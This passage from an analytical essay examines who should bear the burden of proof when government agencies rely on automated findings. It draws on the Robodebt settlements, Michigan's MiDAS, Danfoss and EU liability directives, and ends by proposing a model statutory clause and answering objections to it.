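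The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about what officials had known. These supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out what each group must prove.

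| Claimant | What she can receive | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The government collected money from her on an averaged debt, and she did not really owe all of it | $1,750 | Nothing |
| The government claimed an averaged debt but collected nothing, or no more than she really owed | $1,000 | That the claim caused her financial or other compensable loss |
| Anyone in either group who wants more | Up to $20,000 for non-economic loss and $50,000 for psychiatric illness, plus financial loss and aggravated damages | Each loss, with supporting evidence |
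| Someone who became mentally ill after a close relative or partner died partly because of a Robodebt | An individual assessment | The relationship, the cause of the death and the illness |

This division is mostly sensible, because the government has a record of what it collected but only the claimant can show that she became ill. The requirement to register is harder to defend. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would get nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026, a deadline the court later extended to 15 May. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people registered. The government already knew who the people who hadn't registered were, because it had sent them the notice.

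Paying $1,750 to all 394,000 people who shared the first settlement would have cost about $690 million, but the compensation fund is only $475 million. The fund can cover the fixed payments because most people didn't register, and any money left goes back to the government. The people who ignored Robodebt's first letters had good reason to distrust another letter about it, so their failure to register is poor evidence that they weren't harmed.

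In Michigan, refunds could undo only part of the damage. Gilman reports that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people in two years. More than a thousand declared bankruptcy, and others couldn't get homes or jobs because of their damaged credit scores. The Michigan Supreme Court's 2022 ruling lets people seek damages, but anyone claiming for a bankruptcy will ordinarily have to prove that the accusation caused it.

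The Dutch government likewise made parents apply to its recovery scheme and show that the tax authority had wronged them. Parents who wanted more than the standard payment had to give evidence of their losses. This burden was much lighter than the original demand for every receipt, but it fell on the same families, many of whom no longer had complete records.

An agency that has lost the presumption for a batch should therefore return the money automatically, with interest and a fixed sum for the trouble it caused. It should also tell credit agencies and other departments that the debt was wrong. People should have to apply only for losses that the agency can't know about, such as illness or a lost job.

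### Class actions, reopening and audits

| | Speed | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | Robodebt's first settlement took 19 months, and payments under the second will continue into 2028 | $8.4 million in legal costs for the first case; up to $73.5 million in legal and administrative costs for the second, plus $35 million for a funder | People whose claims the settlement covers, if they register where it requires them to |
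| Automatic reopening | Quick if the agency recorded which program made each finding | Staff time for every file that a computer can't correct | Everyone in the batch |
| Inspector's audit | Usually months, since it needs only a sample | Small for each person affected | Nobody, until an agency or court acts on it |

A class action can force an unwilling government to pay, but someone has to take a large risk to bring it. The judge in the 2021 Robodebt case doubted that a commercial funder would have backed it, and thought it would probably never have happened if the law firm had not agreed to charge a fee only if it won. A funder did support the later appeal, and its $35 million payment comes out of the compensation. That payment was under appeal in August 2026 (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action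 settlement* says that fixed payments will arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments will start only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averages alone.

Class actions aren't available everywhere either. The American court that reviews veterans' claims didn't recognise until August 2018 that it could hear class actions over systemwide problems, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

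An audit can find faults that never come up on appeal. From April 2022, according to Carney, Australia's automatic system for penalising jobseekers did not match the legislation, but the tribunal neither detected this nor referred it to anyone. The department eventually noticed and paused the payment cancellations. An auditor could have found the fault in the first year by checking a random sample of cases against the statute, but not by checking only whether the program had followed its own rules.

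Auditing and reopening work best together, with audit results determining which batches the agency must reopen. Class actions are still needed when an agency refuses to reopen cases, or when people want compensation beyond the money it took. Reopening takes little work only if the agency has recorded which program, data and legal ground led to each finding. In Robodebt, missing labels created a lot of extra work.

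### Correct debts that go uncollected

The main objection to suspending a whole batch is that most of its debts may be real. In the example, an error rate of 15 percent means about 34,000 of the 40,000 people owe the money. Some will spend it while the agency checks, and the agency won't be able to prove every debt.

The cost depends mainly on how many correct findings the agency cancels by mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that each check costs $50 and that checking cancels 90 percent of wrong findings and 10 percent of correct ones. Each wrong finding that stands costs $3,000, and each correct one cancelled costs $1,000. If hardly anyone appeals and the agency keeps collecting, 6,000 wrong findings cost $18 million. If the agency checks the whole batch, 600 wrong findings remain, it cancels 3,400 correct ones and the checks cost $2 million, for a total of $7.2 million.

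At those prices, checking every debt does less harm than continuing without checks once the error rate exceeds about 5.4 percent. A 5 percent limit is therefore reasonable for this kind of debt, though not for every program. If each check cost $150, the break-even rate would be about 9 percent.

A legislature can reduce the losses further by pausing the time limit on recovering debts during the suspension, so that none expire while the agency looks for records. At 4 percent interest, waiting a year for $1,000 costs the agency only $40. The legislature can also let the agency keep collecting debts it has already proved from payslips or bank records.

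The suspension doesn't have to cover people the fault doesn't affect. Suppose 60 of the 200 people in the sample had irregular earnings, and 26 of the 30 errors were theirs. The other 140 people, whose earnings were steady, had four errors, or 3 percent. The agency could ask to keep its presumption for people with steady earnings, but 140 cases are too few to show that their error rate is below the limit. It would first have to pay for a larger sample of this group.

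Governments sometimes also argue that the system is too big to correct. Carney describes how British ministers refused to change the way Universal Credit treats irregular earnings, despite rulings against it, partly because rebuilding the system would cost too much. The cost of a rebuild may justify giving an agency time to repair its program while staff handle the affected cases, but it doesn't justify collecting money from people based on calculations the agency knows are often wrong.

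## Writing the burden into law and answering the objections

Courts have seldom created the protections described so far without a statute to rely on. Legislatures can borrow from European law, which already eases the burden of proof for people who can't see how a pay system or a complicated product works. Some governments have also drawn up duties governing their own use of automated systems.

### When an employer can't explain its pay

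In the 1980s the Danish company Danfoss added individual supplements to basic pay, based partly on mobility, training and seniority. Workers couldn't tell how the company had arrived at each supplement. A union sued on behalf of two women, citing a 6.85 percent pay gap between men and women. The gap couldn't prove that Danfoss had underpaid either woman because of her sex, since the men might have worked there longer.

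Dawson's *Proving Discrimination* explains how the EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in 1989. The court held that women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay if they had to prove more than a difference in average pay. If a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it isn't discriminating. This shifts the burden of persuasion, which the employer can meet by justifying its criteria. According to the Czech government's case summary (Úřad vlády ČR, *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*), Danfoss, the employer, could reward willingness to work irregular hours if the job needed it, and didn't have to justify rewarding length of service at all.

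EU directives later applied a similar rule to race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. In a Bulgarian case that Dawson describes, an electricity company mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district and said it was common knowledge that people there tampered with them. The Court of Justice said a national court could take into account the company's failure to produce any evidence of tampering. An agency that says people with a certain work history often cheat should also have to produce evidence.

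A benefits law could copy *Danfoss* by shifting the burden of proof to the agency when an audit shows that a program is often wrong about people in the claimant's position. The law wouldn't also need to require that the program be opaque. A pay gap can have an innocent explanation, so it makes sense to ask whether the employer has offered one, but a high error rate is a reason for doubt however well the agency explains it.

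The drafter should leave out the European rules' exemption for proceedings in which the court itself investigates the facts. Member states needn't shift the burden in those proceedings, and many tribunals that hear benefit disputes work this way.

### Defective products and the abandoned AI directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively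 difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is "likely".

The word "likely" could cause trouble because its effect depends on the court's ordinary standard of proof. A claimant who shows a 60 percent chance of a defect gains a great deal where courts demand near certainty, but nothing where the standard is already "more likely than not", unless "likely" means something less. The directive also lets the defendant rebut each presumption but does not specify how much evidence that takes. A statute on automated findings should settle both points.

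The directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a wrongly refused benefit. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became mentally ill after being billed for a debt they didn't owe might try to sue the software's vendor. They would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and winning wouldn't cancel the debt.

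The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a revised version of a 2022 proposal, would have come closer to covering disputes with the state. It covered any kind of damage for which national law allows compensation, and the Commission thought it might apply to state liability. The claimant had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output harmed her. If the fault had probably influenced the output, the court would presume that the fault had caused the output. If a defendant ignored an order to disclose evidence, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission did not propose reversing the whole burden of proof, a step businesses had opposed.

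In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October. These reasons concern politics and timing, so they are weak evidence of whether the presumptions would have worked.

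| | What triggers the change | What changes | How the other side can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Danfoss* | An opaque pay system and lower average pay for women across a large group | The employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate | By justifying its criteria |
| Product Liability Directive | Non-disclosure, a broken safety rule or an obvious malfunction; or excessive difficulty of proof and a likely defect or causal link | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both | With evidence against the presumption |
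| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault that probably influenced an AI system's output | The court presumes that the fault caused the output | With evidence against the presumption or, for a high-risk system, by showing that the claimant could reasonably get the proof herself |

All three help a claimant who would otherwise lose if the evidence were balanced. Applicants for benefits and many taxpayers are in that position, but the café worker isn't, because the agency is the one making a claim. If she had to show that its program was probably defective before getting any help, she would be worse off than under the ordinary rule that whoever claims money must prove the debt.

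These models also apply only once a case reaches court. A shop that thinks a customer owes it money usually has to sue, but an agency can keep a person's tax refund or stop their payments without suing first. A rule for agencies therefore has to cover what they do before any hearing.

### Duties that leave the burden where it is

Several governments have instead told agencies to assess, test or disclose their systems, and the EU's privacy law and AI Act partly do the same. These duties produce evidence that a tribunal can use, but they don't determine who loses a case when that evidence is missing.

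Canada's federal departments have followed the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since April 2019. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into use, update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change, and give notice before decisions. GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes the assessment as an online questionnaire. A department's answers about its own system can show an advocate what risks it expected, but they don't prove that a particular finding is right. The Secretariat proposed changes in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so anyone relying on a detail should check the latest text. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive.

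The United States has no general statute on automated decisions by agencies, according to *United States* (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, 2026). Two White House budget office memoranda from April 2025 require federal agencies to report their uses of AI and to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment, to "high-impact" uses. The memoranda mostly aim to speed up adoption, and a later president can revoke them, as President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. Their definition of AI centres on systems that learn or imitate human thinking, so it probably excludes a program that divides a yearly total by 26.

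Australia plans a general framework for automated decisions but does not have one yet. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a computer can make a decision under legislation only with express legislative authority. In *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that give such authority, some with safeguards and some without. These provisions are a natural place for a burden rule, since Parliament already uses them to decide what the computer may do.

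iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework. It also describes a tool that has classified older people's home-care funding since November 2025. Human assessors collected the information but couldn't override the result, even when someone whose health had worsened was given less support. By the time of the article, people had requested 834 internal reviews.

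The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September to require disclosure, human override of high-risk decisions and a quick right to review. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that assessors of older people can now override the tool only when its result is "clearly incorrect". She is right to object, because that phrase sets a standard of proof so high that an assessor who thinks the tool is probably wrong has to leave its result in place.

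A narrower Australian duty begins on 10 December 2026, when bodies covered by the Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains. Although the policies won't show why a particular debt is $2,300, the duty should improve disclosure. In January, the information regulator found that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

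### A model clause

The clause below sets out who must produce what, and who loses if doubt remains. The objections discussed after it lead to four amendments.

1. This section applies when an agency relies on a computer's output to claim a debt, allege fraud, end or refuse a benefit, assess tax or end a person's immigration status.
2. The agency must first give the person the data it used about her and their source, the rule or model and its version, the fact that decided the result, the known error rates, and instructions for correcting the record.
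3. The output calls for an answer only if the agency has filed a test showing that this version meets the legal accuracy limit for people in her position. Otherwise the agency must produce other evidence of the facts it relies on.
4. The person has 60 days to answer, starting when she receives everything that subsection 2 requires. Her own statement counts as an answer. The agency must not collect money, stop a benefit or change her status during that time or, if she disputes the finding, before the tribunal decides.
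5. Once she answers, the tribunal must weigh all the evidence without presuming that the output is correct. If it is still unsure after any inquiries of its own, it must decide the point against the party named in the table.
6. If she doesn't answer, the agency may act against her only if it has met any burden that the table gives it. Her silence counts as evidence only if the agency proves that its notice reached her, and never as evidence of dishonesty.
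7. If the agency withholds anything that subsection 2 requires after the tribunal has set a date for it, the tribunal must disregard the output. If the person bears the burden on that point, the tribunal may also infer that the missing material would have supported her, unless the agency shows otherwise.
8. If the tribunal rejects a finding, the agency must record this in its system and must not act on the same data again without new evidence.

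| Decision | Who must persuade the tribunal, and of what | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | The agency, that it overpaid her and by at least how much | More likely than not |
| Fraud or deception | The agency, that what she told it was false and that she knew this | Clear and convincing |
| Ending or cutting a benefit | The agency, that the legal ground for doing so exists | More likely than not |
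| New application | The applicant, on ordinary facts about herself; the agency, on any disqualification it takes from a database | More likely than not |
| Tax | The taxpayer, on deductions and on transactions she had to record; the authority, on anything it infers from a model or other people's data, if she kept the required records | More likely than not |
| Ending immigration status | The government, on every ground | Clear and convincing |

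Under this clause the café worker would probably never have to search for a payslip. The program spreads earnings evenly, so it would fail the accuracy test for people with irregular shifts. The agency would therefore have to get bank or payroll records before she had to respond. If those records showed wages in three of the fortnights when she drew the allowance, she would have 60 days to explain them. If no records survived, the agency would have no claim.

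The words "at least how much" cover cases like Chaplin's, where he had clearly earned the money but nobody could tell in which of two fortnights. The tribunal would calculate the debt both ways, and if the results were $240 and $310, he would owe $240. This is fairer than cancelling a debt that certainly exists, and the agency still bears the remaining doubt.

Subsection 3 needs regulations to define the groups that an agency must test separately. Without them, an agency could define "people in her position" so broadly that the average would hide the results for the shift workers. A separate section would provide for suspending whole batches that fail a random check.

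Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, would go further for benefit claims. Under their "Golden Rule", a computer could approve a claim by itself, but a human official would review every refusal, and an advocate would by default take up the case of anyone refused. If a legislature can afford only one of these safeguards, it should probably choose the advocate. An official who reviews a refusal may see only the computer's answer, but an advocate can ask the claimant what happened. Sheehy and Ng base their argument on regulatory theory and two Australian case studies, so a legislature should run a pilot first.

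### When only the person knows

Agencies will say that the clause lets people win by keeping quiet. Suppose an agency believes that a woman lives with a partner whose income would reduce her benefit. A shared postal address suggests that he lives with her, but only the couple know whether he does. Under the draft, she could refuse to answer and probably keep the money.

This objection is correct, and subsection 6 needs a further sentence: "The tribunal may draw an inference against a person who, without good reason, refuses a specific request for a fact she is able to know, or for a record that she has or that the agency told her in time to keep."

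She has to be able to answer the request. The agency could ask where the man lived between March and June, but it couldn't ask her to prove that nobody had ever moved in. Even with the amendment, a refusal wouldn't count as evidence of lying.

### What checking costs

In the earlier invented example, where 27 percent of a program's flags are correct, a $50 check finds enough evidence to prove 90 percent of the real debts. The agency therefore spends about $207 on checks for every debt it can prove. It would lose money pursuing any smaller debt, and a tight budget might keep it from pursuing some larger ones.

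A new subsection 9 would reduce this cost: "The agency may drop any debt below an amount that regulations set. It may ask a person about a discrepancy before it complies with subsection 2, if it tells her that it is not yet claiming money." Many people can explain a discrepancy in one phone call. Others will agree that they owe the money. The agency can accept their agreement only after they have seen the material in subsection 2, because otherwise frightened people would agree to debts they don't owe.

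An agency with an accurate system already avoids most of the expense, because subsection 3 requires separate evidence only when a program has failed its test or hasn't had one. In the earlier example where 99 percent of flags were correct, the agency could avoid most of the $18 million in checks, though it would still have to check people with irregular earnings. It would also have to pay for the tests and for better letters, and some real debts would go uncollected. A legislature should budget openly for all of this.

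### Whether fraud would rise

Fraud would probably increase, although it is hard to say by how much. People who know that an agency must prove its case have less to fear from lying, and some will notice that lost records help them. An agency could measure any increase by investigating a random sample of claims each year, starting before the clause takes effect.

The clause limits the damage by treating debts separately from fraud. If a man hid his wages but the agency can't prove by clear and convincing evidence that he did it knowingly, it can't impose the penalty, but it can still recover the overpayment on the ordinary standard of proof.

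It does much less about organised theft. A thief who has redirected someone's pension would keep receiving the payments during the 60-day wait for a hearing. This calls for a new subsection 10: "The agency may hold a payment for up to 14 days if it has specific evidence that someone other than the entitled person would receive it. It must immediately contact the entitled person using details it held before the suspected fraud. Only the tribunal may extend the hold."

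Even that power would hurt honest people. In the earlier example about veterans' bank accounts, 10 of every 12 flagged changes were genuine, so the flag alone shouldn't count as specific evidence, but an attempt to change the account from a device already linked to several thefts would count.

### Whether human officials would do better

An agency could avoid the clause by giving up automation, but its decisions might then get worse. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, list ways that human judgment fails, including tiredness, poor memory and a tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. They also cite the inconsistency of American disability decisions. In their view, an agency should ask whether a tool does a specific task better than its existing staff, not whether the tool is perfect.

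That is the right comparison, but much of their evidence is about predicting whom to detain or inspect, not establishing what someone earned in a particular fortnight. They cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut jailing before trial by up to 42 percent without increasing crime, and help inspectors find up to 600 percent more water polluters.

They also argue that a shared algorithm may be easier to correct than many officials. This is often true, but Robodebt continued for years after tribunal members had identified its fault.

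Their argument exposes a flaw in subsection 1, which covers only findings that rely on a computer's output. An agency could replace a fairly accurate program with hurried clerks and owe people less explanation. The subsection should apply "when an agency makes an adverse finding, whether an official or a computer made it". The other subsections would then treat an official's conclusion like a program's output, so the agency would have to disclose the evidence and reasoning behind it. The agency could gain the benefit of subsection 3 by testing a random sample of its officials' decisions.

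This makes the clause more expensive because it now covers millions of ordinary decisions. Most of them should need little extra work, since an official who has the payslips on file can send copies with the letter. Agencies would also still have a good reason to automate, because testing one program usually costs less than testing the work of a thousand officials.
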